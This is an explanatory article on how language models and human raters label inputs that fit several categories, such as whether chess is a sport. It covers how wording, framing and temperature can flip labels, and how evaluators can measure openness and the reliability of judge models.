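# How AI Systems Classify Inputs That Fit Several Categories, and How Framing Changes the Result

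## When an input fits more than one category

Some inputs fit more than one category. If the question is whether chess is a sport, its organised competition and world rankings suggest that it is, its lack of physical exertion suggests that it isn't, and no further fact about chess settles the matter. An input is *open*, or underdetermined, when two or more categories remain defensible after someone has carefully read its content and the category definitions. Large language models, programs that learn from huge collections of text to predict what comes next, now classify many open inputs. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) mentions an Iowa school district that used ChatGPT in 2023 to screen its whole library catalogue for books depicting "sex acts". When the content of an input doesn't determine its label, something else must, possibly the wording of the question.

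Official bodies have reached different conclusions about whether chess is a sport. The International Olympic Committee recognised the International Chess Federation (FIDE, its French acronym) in 1999, by FIDE's own account, and FIDE's *Chess joins the International World Games Association* (2026) records an April 2026 vote that admitted it to the association behind the World Games. The British sports councils turned down an application that the English Chess Federation made in 2008, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Games and Sports* (2023), because the European Sports Charter defines sport as "all forms of physical activity" with certain aims and the councils did not consider chess a physical activity. In Ireland the matter is still pending. The Irish Times' *‘A national phenomenon’* (2026) describes a request for recognition that the Irish Chess Union sent to a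 parliamentary committee. Recognition can lead to grants, and in 2025 the governing bodies for snooker and handball received €115,000 and €130,000 respectively.

These bodies disagree about which features of chess count toward its classification, but hardly at all about what happens at the board. The nearest thing to a factual dispute comes from a FIDE spokesman, who told The Irish Times that nobody can play well without being in good physical condition. Even if he is right, that doesn't settle whether exertion is part of chess or only supports it, since fitness presumably helps surgeons through long operations too.

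Public opinion does not settle the question either. In February 2024, YouGov asked 2,012 British adults which activities were real sports, and 72% said chess was not, while 21% said it was. When asked what makes a sport real, 65% named physical skill, 51% physical exertion and 30% a governing body. These answers are good evidence of where most Britons draw the line, but they do not show that the minority is wrong.

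### Four reasons for an unstable label

Suppose a system labels chess a sport on Monday and not a sport on Tuesday. The cause may be an ambiguous term, a vague term, missing information or an error, and each has a different remedy.

An *ambiguous* term has several separate meanings. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give "harmful" as an example, since harm can be physical, emotional or reputational. Two people who argue over whether a film is harmful may agree about what it contains but have different harms in mind. Specifying which meaning applies resolves the ambiguity.

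A *vague* term, such as "tall", has one meaning with no sharp boundary, so there is no correct answer to whether a man of 180 cm is tall. Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* illustrates this with two curves. On the first, the answer jumps from no to yes at a fixed threshold. On the second, the threshold varies between judgments, following a normal distribution with a mean of 180 cm and a standard deviation of 5 cm. The probability that a man counts as tall is then the probability that his height exceeds the threshold, which is 50% at 180 cm, about 84% at 185 cm and about 98% at 190 cm. People's judgments somewhat resemble the second curve. The same entry reports that people disagree about whether an elevator is a vehicle, and that individuals answer the question inconsistently. We should therefore expect some instability from any person or machine judging a borderline case.

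Missing information differs from ambiguity, though the two are easy to confuse. The word "uncle" covers both a mother's brother and a father's brother, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes it as unspecified on this point, not ambiguous. Someone who knows only that Tom is Anna's uncle cannot say whether he belongs to her mother's family, but one more fact would settle it. A practical check is to look for a fact that would decide the label and, if one exists, obtain it. Borderline cases fail this check, since even measuring the 180 cm man to the nearest micrometre does not help. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on vagueness discusses this feature as "inquiry resistance".

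Lastly, the system may be wrong. A model that calls a whale a fish in answer to a biology question has made an error, because the definitions and the facts allow only one label. If its answer changes to "mammal" when someone rewords the question, that shows the model is unreliable on this question, not that whales are hard to classify.

Deciding whether chess is a sport involves both ambiguity and vagueness, a mixture that Gur-Arieh and colleagues consider common. "Sport" can mean a physical contest, or it can mean organised competition under rules with rankings and titles. Even under the first meaning, someone must decide how much physical effort is enough. Both problems arose in a European tax case about bridge, the card game. The English Bridge Union wanted a tax exemption for services linked to sport, and the relevant directive did not define the word. The advocate general, who advises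 the court before it rules, concluded that sport need not include a physical element, as Tax Journal (2017) reported. The judges reached the opposite result on bridge, using a standard that is itself vague. Sport in the directive requires a "not negligible" physical element, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Duplicate bridge is not a ‘sport’* (2017), and bridge does not have one.

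### How a language model produces a label

A language model labels an input by generating text, rather than by looking it up in a list of sports. It generates text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The label is whatever the next token or tokens spell out.

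For a yes/no question, two of these probabilities matter most, and a convenient way to compare them is the *log-odds*, the logarithm of one divided by the other:

$$\ell = \log \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})}$$

Zero means an even chance, a positive number favours yes and a negative number favours no. The scale has no upper or lower limit, which makes shifts easier to compare than they are in percentages, where values bunch up near 0 and 100. Armstrong (2026) includes the question "Is chess a sport?" in *Written Once, Read Differently*, a study of how a model's earlier answers steer its later ones. Because "Yes", "yes" and "yes" with a space in front are different tokens, Armstrong adds up the probabilities of each word's variants before dividing.

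To produce an answer, the software usually *samples* a token, drawing at random according to the computed probabilities. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the draw is. The software divides the scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so with two single-token answers it divides the log-odds too. A temperature below 1 widens any lead one answer has. At temperature 0, by convention, the software always takes the most probable token.

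| Log-odds | Chance of "yes" at temperature 1 | At temperature 0.1 | At temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | over 99.9% | always yes |
| 0.2 | 55% | 88% | always yes |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | a tie, which the software breaks by some fixed rule |
| −0.2 | 45% | 12% | always no |

In the middle rows, the model only slightly favors one answer. At temperature 0, a model with log-odds of 0.2 answers yes every time, even though the probabilities are only 55% for yes and 45% for no. A change of wording that lowers the log-odds by just 0.4, to −0.2, makes it answer no every time. At temperature 1, the label may change by chance between two runs of the same prompt, so a single answer to each of two wordings is almost no evidence of how the wording affects the label.

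Training affects these probabilities in two stages. A *base model* has learned only to continue text, and after "Is chess a sport?" it may well continue with "Is poker?", as if the line came from a list of questions. *Instruction tuning* trains the model further on requests paired with suitable responses, often with human ratings too. The tuned model puts most of its probability on text that answers the question, or on a single word if the user asks for one. Instruction tuning can also shift the balance between "yes" and "no". Nothing in this process requires the model to compare chess with a definition of sport. The model may write out such a comparison before it answers, and the final probabilities then depend on that written reasoning too.

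A forced choice is an instruction to pick one label from a fixed list, so the output is a single label whatever the probabilities were. For example, a model that can answer freely might begin with "It depends" 60% of the time, "Yes" 20% and "No" 20%. If the prompt allows only yes or no, and the balance between them stays the same, each has an even chance, which is a log-odds of zero. When the model prints "Yes", the reader sees the same answer as for football. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that models conceal ambiguity in this way on a large scale. The reader can't safely infer from the log-odds that an input is open, either, because they describe the model's answer to one prompt, whereas openness depends on the input and the definitions. A model can strongly favor one answer for an open input, or be evenly split over a settled one such as a whale.

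### Wording, framing and order

If the log-odds depend on all the text so far, they can depend on parts that are irrelevant to chess. A *flip* is a change of label when the question's form changes but the input stays the same. Three kinds of change to the form can cause a flip.

An *equivalent rewording* changes neither the logical content of the question nor the information supplied. For example, "Is chess a sport?" and "Is it true that chess is a sport?" are equivalent. "Is chess officially a sport?" adds only one word to the first question, but it is not equivalent because it is about whether an authority recognizes chess as a sport.

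*Framing* is a presentation of the same facts that suggests a role, a purpose, a focus or an answer. Compare these two prompts:

- "Although chess players sit still, they compete for world titles. Is chess a sport?"
- "Chess players sit still, although they compete for world titles. Is chess a sport?"

Both contain the same two facts in the same order. They differ only in where "although" appears, which changes the emphasis. A prompt can also frame the question by opening with "You are a sports journalist" or by saying that the answer is surely obvious.

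*Order* covers the sequence of answer options, facts, or earlier questions in the conversation. A minimal example is changing "Is chess a sport? Answer Yes or No" to "Is chess a sport? Answer No or Yes". This swap is an equivalent rewording, but it deserves its own category because anyone can make it mechanically and be sure the meaning hasn't changed.

The idea that presentation alone can reverse a choice goes back to the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In their best-known experiment, published in 1981, people chose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. Among those told that the safe option would save 200 people, 72% preferred it to a gamble. Among those told that 400 people would die under the safe option, 22% did, even though the outcomes were identical.

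### When a label ought to change

A change of label is legitimate if the new wording adds relevant information or changes the task; otherwise, it is a fault.

Legal definitions clearly show how the classification task can change. The German tax code lists the promotion of sport among charitable purposes and specifies that chess counts as sport ("Schach gilt als Sport"; copy published by the Bezirksregierung Düsseldorf, 2017). A model should therefore say yes if asked whether chess is a sport under that clause, and no if asked whether it met the Charter's definition as the British sports councils applied it. Both answers are correct, although they look inconsistent. The Court of Justice similarly limited its own ruling, saying that its task was to interpret "sport" in the context of one directive, not to determine the word's meaning in general. The German clause doesn't carry over to other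 settings either. The law firm Oppenhoff (2022) reads it as a legal fiction, which makes sense only if sport otherwise requires physical activity.

Added information can also give someone a reason to change their answer. A person who has never heard of chess and learns that it has world championships has a reason to move towards yes. Starting the question with "Is it true that", moving an "although" or listing the options as "No or Yes" gives nobody such a reason. If a model's label changes after one of these edits, the fault is that the label depends on form, though both labels may be defensible for an open input.

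Some prompts are hard to sort with this test. In 2017, YouGov told 2,950 British adults that some countries consider chess a sport and some, including the UK, do not, and then asked whether it should be considered one. This was new information for respondents who did not know that countries differ. Whether it was relevant depends on the task, since foreign practice might reasonably bear on what policy ought to be but has much less to do with what the word means. Mentioning the UK is also framing, because it hints at which answer is the British one. Roles raise a similar difficulty. "You are a sports journalist" changes the task if the newspaper has a rule about what goes on the sports pages, but adds nothing relevant if it has none. In such cases, the person who writes the prompt has to decide beforehand whether the addition should matter, because it is tempting to call any change in the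 answer legitimate after seeing it.

The test also applies when a model's label stays the same. If someone quotes the German clause and asks about German tax, the task has changed, and a model that still answers no has failed to adjust.

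## Checking that the content leaves the category open

A model that changes its label because someone moved an "although" has a fault whether or not the content leaves the category open, but the remedy differs. When the content settles the category, the aim is to get the model to give the correct label under every wording. Getting it to repeat one label for an open input would make it consistent without making it right. It therefore helps to check that the content leaves the category open before attributing a changed label to the framing.

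No instrument measures openness directly, so the evidence comes from disagreement among attentive people, disagreement among different models, and *response sets*, which list all the labels a rater considers acceptable for an input. Response sets match the definition of openness most closely, since a rater who accepts both labels for chess is reporting that both are defensible. Disagreement is less direct evidence but much easier to find, because most datasets record only one label per rater.

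### What a forced choice hides

Suppose 100 people must answer yes or no to "Is chess a sport?", and 60 say yes. Any of three quite different groups could produce this result.

| Number of people who | Two camps | Everyone accepts both | A mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| accept only "yes" | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| accept only "no" | 40 | 0 | 10 |
| accept both | 0 | 100 | 60 |
| accept both, but say "yes" if they must choose | 0 | 60 | 30 |
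| **say "yes" in the forced choice** | **60** | **60** | **60** |
| accept "yes" at all | 60 | 100 | 90 |
| accept "no" at all | 40 | 100 | 70 |

A 60/40 split can come from two camps that each think the other is wrong, or from people who all accept both labels and pick one only because they have to. The wording of the question probably matters most to people who accept both labels, since the content gives them no reason to prefer either.

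The arithmetic is simple. Let $a$ be the share of people who accept only "yes", $c$ the share who accept both, and $f$ the fraction of those who accept both that say "yes" when they must choose. Then

$$P(\text{forced "yes"}) = a + f\,c$$

The forced choice reveals only the left-hand side, and infinitely many combinations of $a$, $c$ and $f$ fit it. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, prove more generally that, under their model of how raters choose, forced choices determine the response sets only if the task has a separate option for every possible response set. For a yes/no question, it is enough to add "Maybe" and tell raters to pick it whenever both answers are reasonable. Without that instruction, some people will also pick "Maybe" when they don't know. With four labels there are 15 possible response sets, so it is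 easier to let raters tick every label that applies.

A unanimous answer doesn't prove that an input is settled. Under the formula, if everyone accepts both labels and $f$ is 1, the result is 100 to 0. This could easily happen if the instructions tell people to say "yes" when in doubt. A 60/40 split also doesn't prove that an input is open. Poorly informed people might split 60/40 over whether a whale is a fish, and one side would be wrong. The YouGov poll on chess has the same limitation, since some respondents might also have accepted the opposite answer.

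### Choosing a judge model by the usual method

The difference between forced choices and response sets matters when people select a *judge model*, a language model that grades or classifies the outputs of other models. Developers usually validate a judge by collecting several human ratings per item, treating the most common rating as correct, and counting how often the judge matches it. This assumes that each item has one correct rating. Guerdan and colleagues call it *rating indeterminacy* when a rater could consider more than one rating correct, which is openness in a rating task. They split validating a judge into three decisions.

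*Elicitation* is how the raters answer, either with one label (a forced choice) or with every label they find acceptable (a response set). *Aggregation* is how several people's ratings become one record per item. An evaluator can reduce forced choices to the majority label or to the share of raters who chose each label. Response sets can be reduced to the share of raters who accept each label, or to a list of the labels whose share exceeds a threshold. The *agreement metric* then compares the judge's record with the human one. For majority labels, this is often the hit rate, which is the proportion of matches. For acceptance shares, Guerdan and colleagues recommend the mean squared error, which sums the squared differences between the human and judge shares for each item and averages those sums over items.

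This can change which judge looks better. Suppose all the human raters find both "toxic" and "not toxic" acceptable for a comment, but 60% say "not toxic" when they must choose, making it the majority label. Judge A accepts only "not toxic". Judge B accepts both, but says "toxic" when it must choose. A's hit rate is 1 and B's is 0. The acceptance shares for "toxic" and "not toxic" are (1, 1) for the raters, (0, 1) for A and (1, 1) for B, so the squared error is 1 for A and 0 for B. A moderation team that wants to remove everything one could reasonably call toxic should prefer B, which the usual validation would have rejected. A team that removes only comments that are toxic on every reading would want this comment classified as "not toxic". Guerdan and colleagues argue that whoever uses the judge should make this decision, and a forced choice prevents them from doing so because it records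 only how the raters resolved the case.

The final version of the study covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Guerdan and colleagues report that judges selected with forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than judges selected with response sets, though on some tasks both methods pick the same judge. They measured how well the judges decided which outputs to filter and how well they estimated how common a property is among the outputs.

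A larger reservation is that the existing datasets contained only forced choices by the human raters, so the researchers had to reconstruct the human response sets. To do this, they assumed a range of values for the probability that a rater who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. They took the range from the judge models, which they could ask for both kinds of answer. If people accept a second label much less often than these models do, the headline figure overstates the harm done by the usual validation. In an earlier version of the paper, the best forced-choice metric did almost as well as response sets until this probability reached roughly 0.2 to 0.3.

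Evaluators can still use a large set of existing forced choices if they collect both a forced choice and a response set (all the labels a rater accepts) for a small subset of items. From these paired ratings, they can estimate how raters choose when they accept both labels. In experiments by Guerdan and colleagues, 100 paired ratings were enough to select judges nearly as good as those selected with full response sets. The correction assumes that raters who accept the same labels also choose among them in the same way, which may not be true.

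### Do people and models disagree about the same texts?

Response sets are rare in existing data, so this check has to rely heavily on disagreement. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, tested whether people and models disagree about the same texts. They took 14 published political science studies, chose one yes/no concept from each, such as whether a campaign message attacks the opponent, and drew 100 texts at random from each study's collection. Thirteen of the studies came from three leading journals. The researchers added the fourteenth, about whether United Nations speeches present climate change as a security threat, because they expected it to be hard for models.

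The researchers prepared a *codebook* for each study, with the written definitions and rules that coders follow. Thirteen models from six developers labelled every text. They ranged from Mistral 7B, a small model from May 2024, to GPT-5.5, from April 2026. The three researchers labelled the same texts with the same codebooks. They were PhD students with training in political science but without special expertise in all 14 topics. They did not practise or discuss difficult cases, because that would have given them information the models lacked. A trained team would probably have agreed more often.

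The study measures agreement with *Krippendorff's alpha*, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}$$

The observed disagreement is how often two coders give the same text different labels. The expected disagreement is how often two labels drawn at random from all the labels in the study would differ. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

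The correction makes a large difference when one label is rare. If half the labels are "yes", random pairs differ 50% of the time, and coders who disagree on 10% of texts have an alpha of 1 − 0.10/0.50 = 0.80. If only a tenth of the labels are "yes", random pairs differ 18% of the time, and the same 10% disagreement gives an alpha of about 0.44. Two of the 14 studies show this. In one, coders agreed 88% of the time on whether World Bank loan conditions concerned fiscal policy, and alpha was 0.73. In the other, coders agreed 90% of the time on whether interviews with diplomats concerned commercial issues, but alpha was only 0.37. Small differences in alpha between studies mean little, because changing a single label can move alpha a lot when there are 100 texts and the label is rare.

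Agreement among the three coders, measured by alpha, ranged from 0.87 for attacks on opponents to −0.02 for emotive rhetoric in parliamentary speeches, where they agreed no more than chance would predict. Nakamura and colleagues therefore split the studies into two groups of seven.

| | Studies with higher human agreement | Studies with lower human agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha among the three coders | 0.61 | 0.28 |
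| Alpha between models and coders, without Mistral 7B | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| Models match one coder when the other two agree | 89% | 81% |
| Models match one coder when the other two disagree | 66% | 65% |
| Disagreement among models when the coders are unanimous | 0.075 | 0.085 |
| Disagreement among models when the coders split | 0.250 | 0.239 |

Apart from Mistral 7B, the models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. In the studies with lower agreement, they did slightly better, possibly because individual coders make more random mistakes than the models do. If so, some of the human disagreement in those studies comes from mistakes rather than from content that leaves the category open.

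The lower rows of the table are more direct evidence of whether a text is open. For the match rates, the researchers set aside one of the three coders and called a text clear if the other two agreed and ambiguous if they didn't. They then compared each model with the coder they had set aside, and repeated this for each coder. Models matched that coder far less often on the ambiguous texts. The last two rows measure disagreement among the models as $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of "yes" answers among the 13 models. This is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they are evenly divided. Disagreement among the models was about three times as high on texts where the coders disagreed as on texts where they agreed.

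Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguity in the texts or codebooks, and that a mismatch with a human label is not automatically a model error. The data support this, but models are far from perfect at detecting texts that divide people. An 11 to 2 vote among the models gives a value of 0.26, so an average of 0.25 means that the models could have been evenly divided on at most about half of the texts that split the coders. A search for only evenly divided votes would miss the rest.

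The researchers also varied the prompts. For most models, small changes altered the labels significantly more often on texts that the coders disagreed about. When rewording a prompt changes a model's label on a text that also divides careful readers, the wording probably had an effect because the content was not decisive. If everyone else labels the text the same way, a defect in the model is more likely. Both inferences rest on a tendency across many texts, so neither is safe for a single one.

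The authors were also the coders and might have shared expectations about which texts would be difficult, so they ran two checks with outsiders. In three of the studies, the original annotators had labelled the same concept, and the authors disagreed with them no more than with one another. The authors also recruited five political scientists with relevant expertise, two for the climate study and three for the World Bank study. In each study, these specialists labelled the ten texts on which the models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least. The specialists agreed with each other 93% of the time on the first group and 60% on the second. Coin tosses would produce 50% agreement, so expertise did not resolve the second group. The specialists' labels are stronger evidence than the authors' own, although they cover only 40 texts.

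### How the codebook affects openness

Whether an input leaves the category open depends on the definitions, so changing them can settle the category. Nakamura and colleagues tested this on a study of American officials' advice during Cold War crises, where coders had to say whether a text discussed the adversary's domestic politics. They rewrote the codebook with clearer definitions, more explicit rules about what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. On the same 100 texts, agreement among the three coders, measured by alpha, rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Several recent models reached an alpha between 0.54 and 0.64 with the coders.

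The coders' improvement is hard to interpret by itself, because they had written the new rules and had seen the texts before. The models had neither advantage, so their improvement is better evidence that the problem was in the old codebook. But two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, agreed less with the coders under the longer instructions, presumably because they could not follow them consistently.

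A rise from 0.27 to 0.64 means that many of these texts only seemed open because nobody had said where the boundary lay, though a good deal of disagreement remained under the new rules. One practical test of a label that looks open is to write a more precise rule and ask the same question again. If careful coders now agree, the earlier codebook was underspecified. But a rule can also create agreement by stipulating the answer. A codebook with the rule "count chess as a sport" would bring alpha close to 1 on chess without showing that the ordinary meaning of "sport" had ever included it. Nakamura and colleagues similarly warn that coding every unclear case as "no" may raise agreement while making the labels a worse measure of the concept.

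### Text, policy or values in safety labels

Developers use safety labels to train and test models, and the labels often conflict. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) had five models label responses as safe or unsafe. The responses came from the drugs, weapons and banned substances category of BeaverTails, a widely used safety dataset. Any two models gave conflicting labels to roughly 10 to 20% of the responses. The five models were GPT-4o, a smaller version of it, and three small Qwen models, so the rate may differ for current frontier models.

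We can't tell from that percentage alone how many of the samples are open. Annotators may disagree because the text is borderline, the policy is unclear, or their values differ. An unclear policy is an obvious possible cause in BeaverTails, which provides only the labels "safe" and "unsafe", without detailed guidelines. But annotators can also disagree over a clear text. In a controlled test, Oesterling and colleagues told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one version and drugs as safe in another. The two versions labelled the same texts differently solely because their instructions differed.

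Oesterling and colleagues distinguish three causes of conflict between annotators. *Operational failure* means that an annotator misunderstood the task or did it badly, *policy ambiguity* means that the written rules allow more than one reading, and *value pluralism* means that annotators hold different views about what is harmful. Better training and quality control can reduce operational failures, and clearer rules can reduce ambiguity. When values differ, someone has to decide whose view should count, and teams that use a majority vote make that decision without noticing.

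To tell these causes apart in human ratings, they used the DICES dataset, in which 123 people each rated 350 conversations between users and a model. For each rater, they fitted simple rules that predict the "unsafe" labels from features of the conversation, and compared these with rules fitted to safety experts' labels. Some raters had marked a conversation as unsafe whenever the user said something harmful, even if the model responded safely. Raters were supposed to judge only the model's response, so this was an operational failure and did not show that those conversations left the category open.

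Other raters objected when the model changed the subject instead of contradicting a harmful claim, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts called these responses safe, but the policy did not clearly cover them, so either label was defensible. In another case, the user claimed that the Earth is flat and surrounded by an ice wall, and the model replied kindly before changing the subject to Mount Everest. Millennial raters considered this reply unsafe more often than older raters did. Oesterling and colleagues present the difference as an example of different safety priorities, but stress that they don't claim age caused it.

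The line between an ambiguous policy and a disagreement about values is not sharp. One example is a rule that outputs should encourage freedom, equality and brotherhood. Making that rule precise would require deciding whose idea of freedom it means, which is a choice between values. The flat-Earth case may be similar. A policy could state whether a model must correct false claims, but some raters would still think the policy was wrong.

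One way to investigate a conflict between annotators is to remind them what they are supposed to label, then clarify the policy if they still disagree. A conflict that ends after the reminder was an operational failure, and one that ends after the clarification was a problem with the policy. If the annotators still disagree, and each can explain how the other reached the opposite label, the most plausible explanation is a difference in values. The procedure works less well for models because their explanations may not reflect how they produced the label.

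### When agreement or disagreement misleads

Agreement can come from a shared habit. The 13 models in the political science study have different developers, but they presumably learned from overlapping collections of text, so thirteen matching labels are weaker evidence than thirteen independent opinions. The same applies to three coders from the same field. A more specific worry is that GPT-5.5 drafted parts of that study's codebooks and was then one of the coders. The authors checked the drafts against the published articles, and Nakamura and colleagues repeated the analysis on three further studies with independently written codebooks. In one of these, on nostalgia in party manifestos, disagreement among the models was 0.163 where the original coders agreed and 0.304 where they didn't. In another, on economic and social policy in British manifestos, the difference was smaller (0.276 versus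 0.364) and not quite statistically significant. So the main pattern doesn't depend entirely on the drafted codebooks, though it looks weaker in some tasks.

Disagreement, on the other hand, can come from carelessness. Nakamura and colleagues recruited 165 people online, each of whom labelled 20 texts from one study. In the climate and World Bank studies, these workers agreed 60% of the time on texts that were easy for the models and 66% of the time on hard ones. A researcher with only the crowd labels might conclude that all of these texts were open, even though the specialists agreed almost perfectly on half of them. Across all 14 studies, the workers did disagree more on contested texts, by 10 to 14 percentage points on the same 0-to-0.5 scale. Their labels therefore contain some information about openness, but they are very noisy.

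Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) found in *Rating Roulette* that a single judge model's scores also vary between runs. When two models give different labels, then, they may disagree no more than repeated runs of either model would. Running each model several times on the same prompt makes it possible to compare the variation within models with the variation between them. Variation within a model can be meaningful, since a model with log-odds near zero will give both labels at temperature 1. According to Nakamura and colleagues, repeated runs of one model can also help identify ambiguous texts, with varying success.

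A few texts with undisputed labels help to distinguish careless raters from categories that are open. If a rater says that a whale is a fish under a biological definition, that rater's split vote on chess deserves little weight. Nakamura and colleagues advise researchers to drop models that agree with people much less than people agree with each other. However, this would also remove a model with an unusual but defensible reading, and make the models look more unanimous than they were.

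Shared habits are harder to detect because counting votes doesn't reveal them. Someone has to ask for the best reason for the label nobody chose and check it against the definitions. Response sets need the same check, since a rater may tick both labels out of politeness or to save effort. A language model can produce a reason for almost any label, such as that a whale is a fish because it has fins and lives in the sea. The definition of a fish rules out that reason, but the ordinary meaning of "sport" doesn't rule out organised competition as a reason to call chess a sport.

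Some inputs will remain doubtful after these checks, and how to treat them depends on the purpose. Nakamura and colleagues use judgments of ambiguity to put bounds on averages, and they advise treating a text as ambiguous whenever a defensible alternative remains possible, because missing one makes the bounds too narrow. For someone investigating a flip, that policy can hide the model's errors, because a flip on an input wrongly marked as ambiguous will be attributed to the input.

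## Changing the wording and framing while the content stays the same

An evaluator can test whether a label depends on the wording by asking about the same input in several ways and comparing the labels. The evaluator needs to decide beforehand which changes should not affect the label, and to know how often the label changes when the same question is repeated word for word.

### Three groups of variants

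The set starts with a plain base question. Each variant changes one feature of it, so if the label changes, the cause is either that feature or chance. A *flip pair* is two forms of a question that pose the same decision but differ in one feature.

| Kind of variant | Example | Does a changed label count against the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent rewording | "Is it the case that chess is a sport?" | Yes |
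| Framing that directs attention | "Think about how chess players use their bodies. Is chess a sport?" | Yes, unless the definition gives that feature special weight |
| Framing that assigns a role | "You are a sports journalist. Is chess a sport?" | Yes, unless the role comes with a rule about the label |
| Framing that implies the asker's view | "I've always considered chess a sport. Is it one?" | Yes, unless the asker adds a reason or shows which meaning of "sport" they have in mind |

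Instructions about what to pay attention to and instructions to take on a role belong in one group because both tell the model how to approach the input without saying which label the asker expects. They are harder to judge than rewordings because people give them for good reasons. For example, a student told to check an essay for contradictions might find one they had missed. The change shows that the student's first reading was careless, and the second label may well be better. If the input and the definitions are the same, a careful classifier would have considered the relevant features under either instruction.

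An asker's opinion is sometimes evidence. If someone says they consider chess a sport, this suggests that both labels are defensible, since at least one person accepts that one, but it gives little reason to switch from "not a sport" to "sport". When a term is ambiguous, though, the opinion may show which meaning the asker intends, and an answer that uses that meaning fits the question better.

Evaluators should write two versions of each framing, one towards each category, and word each version in several ways. Otherwise they can't tell whether the framing or a particular word changed the label.

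### Repeating one prompt

Running each wording only once cannot show whether the wording determines the label. If a model outputs "yes" under five of ten wordings, those five may always produce "yes" and the others always "no", or every wording could produce "yes" half the time.

Repeated runs can. Let $q_j$ be the share of "yes" answers when the evaluator repeats wording $j$ many times, and let $\bar q$ be the average of these shares. The variance of a single answer then has two parts:

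$$\bar q(1-\bar q) = \underbrace{\text{average of } q_j(1-q_j)}_{\text{variation between runs}} + \underbrace{\text{variance of } q_j \text{ across wordings}}_{\text{variation between wordings}}$$

The left-hand side is 0.25 whether five wordings always give "yes" and five always give "no", or every $q_j$ is 0.5. The wording accounts for all of it in the first case and none of it in the second.

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) similarly separate variation between standard test questions from variation between forms of the same question. For some models, the form accounted for up to half the variance in whether answers were correct. They ran each form only once, so that share also includes any variation between runs, and they treat it as an upper bound.

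Temperature strongly affects this baseline. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, ran judge models five times with identical prompts, on 100 samples per model. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance on the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha. Kappa was 0.89 at a temperature close to zero and 0.39 at a temperature of 0.7. Someone who compared wordings at 0.7 without repeating any of them would find a lot of disagreement and could easily blame the wording for it.

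A temperature near zero, by contrast, makes a fixed prompt look perfectly stable even when the model only slightly favours one label. A new wording that shifts this preference slightly can then reverse every answer.

### Checking that a rewording is equivalent

Subasic and colleagues took established judge prompts and had the language model Claude 3 Opus write four rewordings of each. Human annotators reviewed the rewordings for meaning. Three language models also rated the similarity of the prompts in each pair, with averages between 79% and 84%. A program that compares sentence meanings numerically gave an average similarity of 0.93 out of 1. The rewordings used rather different words, with a vocabulary overlap of only 0.38.

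These scores are weak evidence of equivalence. "Is chess officially a sport?" would probably score as very similar to "Is chess a sport?", although the two aren't equivalent. In a better check, three people looked at pairs of prompts and rated whether both required the same evaluation task. The average rating was 76 out of 100, and the raters largely agreed. That is fairly high, but an average doesn't reveal which pairs aren't equivalent, and a few such pairs could produce many of the flips.

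One of the paper's examples of rewording may change the meaning. The original prompt asks whether a response is "understandable", and the rewording asks whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". A dense legal explanation can be understandable without being easy, so someone could reasonably answer yes to the original and no to the rewording. Subasic and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that "easy" may raise the standard a response has to meet. They also discuss prompts that differ in whether they explain the ends of a rating scale. Adding such an explanation is more than strict rewording because it gives the judge information about the task.

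Romanou and colleagues accept a change if it neither alters the correct answer nor removes information needed to find it. A judge model checked 100 examples for each combination of test and change, and three experts also checked samples of the riskiest changes, such as typing errors and deleted words. Of the judged cases, 99.8% kept all the crucial information. This criterion works well for questions with known answers, but an open input has no correct answer to preserve, so the reviewer should instead ask whether the rewording changes which labels are defensible. Response sets can help, because a person who accepts both labels under one wording and only one under the other has either noticed a difference in meaning or been swayed by the framing, and the evaluator can ask which.

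### How much rewording changes the labels of judge models

The main experiment in *Prompt Lottery* used 12 datasets and six types of judging task, in 33 combinations. Five models judged each combination with five prompts, the original and four rewordings, for a total of 825 conditions. Some tasks were yes/no questions about a chatbot's reply, such as whether it was interesting. Others required a score from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 10. The temperature was close to zero throughout.

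The paper's average kappa for agreement across the five wordings is 0.24 in the text but 0.40 in the table of results by model and task. The lower figure may also pool answers from different models, which would reduce it. The task averages in the following list come from that table.

| What the model judged | Average kappa across five wordings |
|---|---|
| Whether the evidence supports an answer | 0.69 |
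| Whether an answer is correct | 0.47 |
| Whether a reply is interesting | 0.39 |
| Whether a reply is specific | 0.39 |
| Whether a text has the same content as a reference | 0.39 |
| Whether a reply is understandable | 0.31 |
| How good an open-ended response is | 0.28 |
| Whether a reply is of good quality | 0.26 |

Every value is well below the 0.89 for repeated runs of a fixed prompt, so rewording clearly affects the labels. The two tasks with the firmest criteria are the most stable, as one would expect if more inputs are open when the question is whether a reply is interesting. But the experiment did not check which inputs were open, so vague instructions could also explain the difference.

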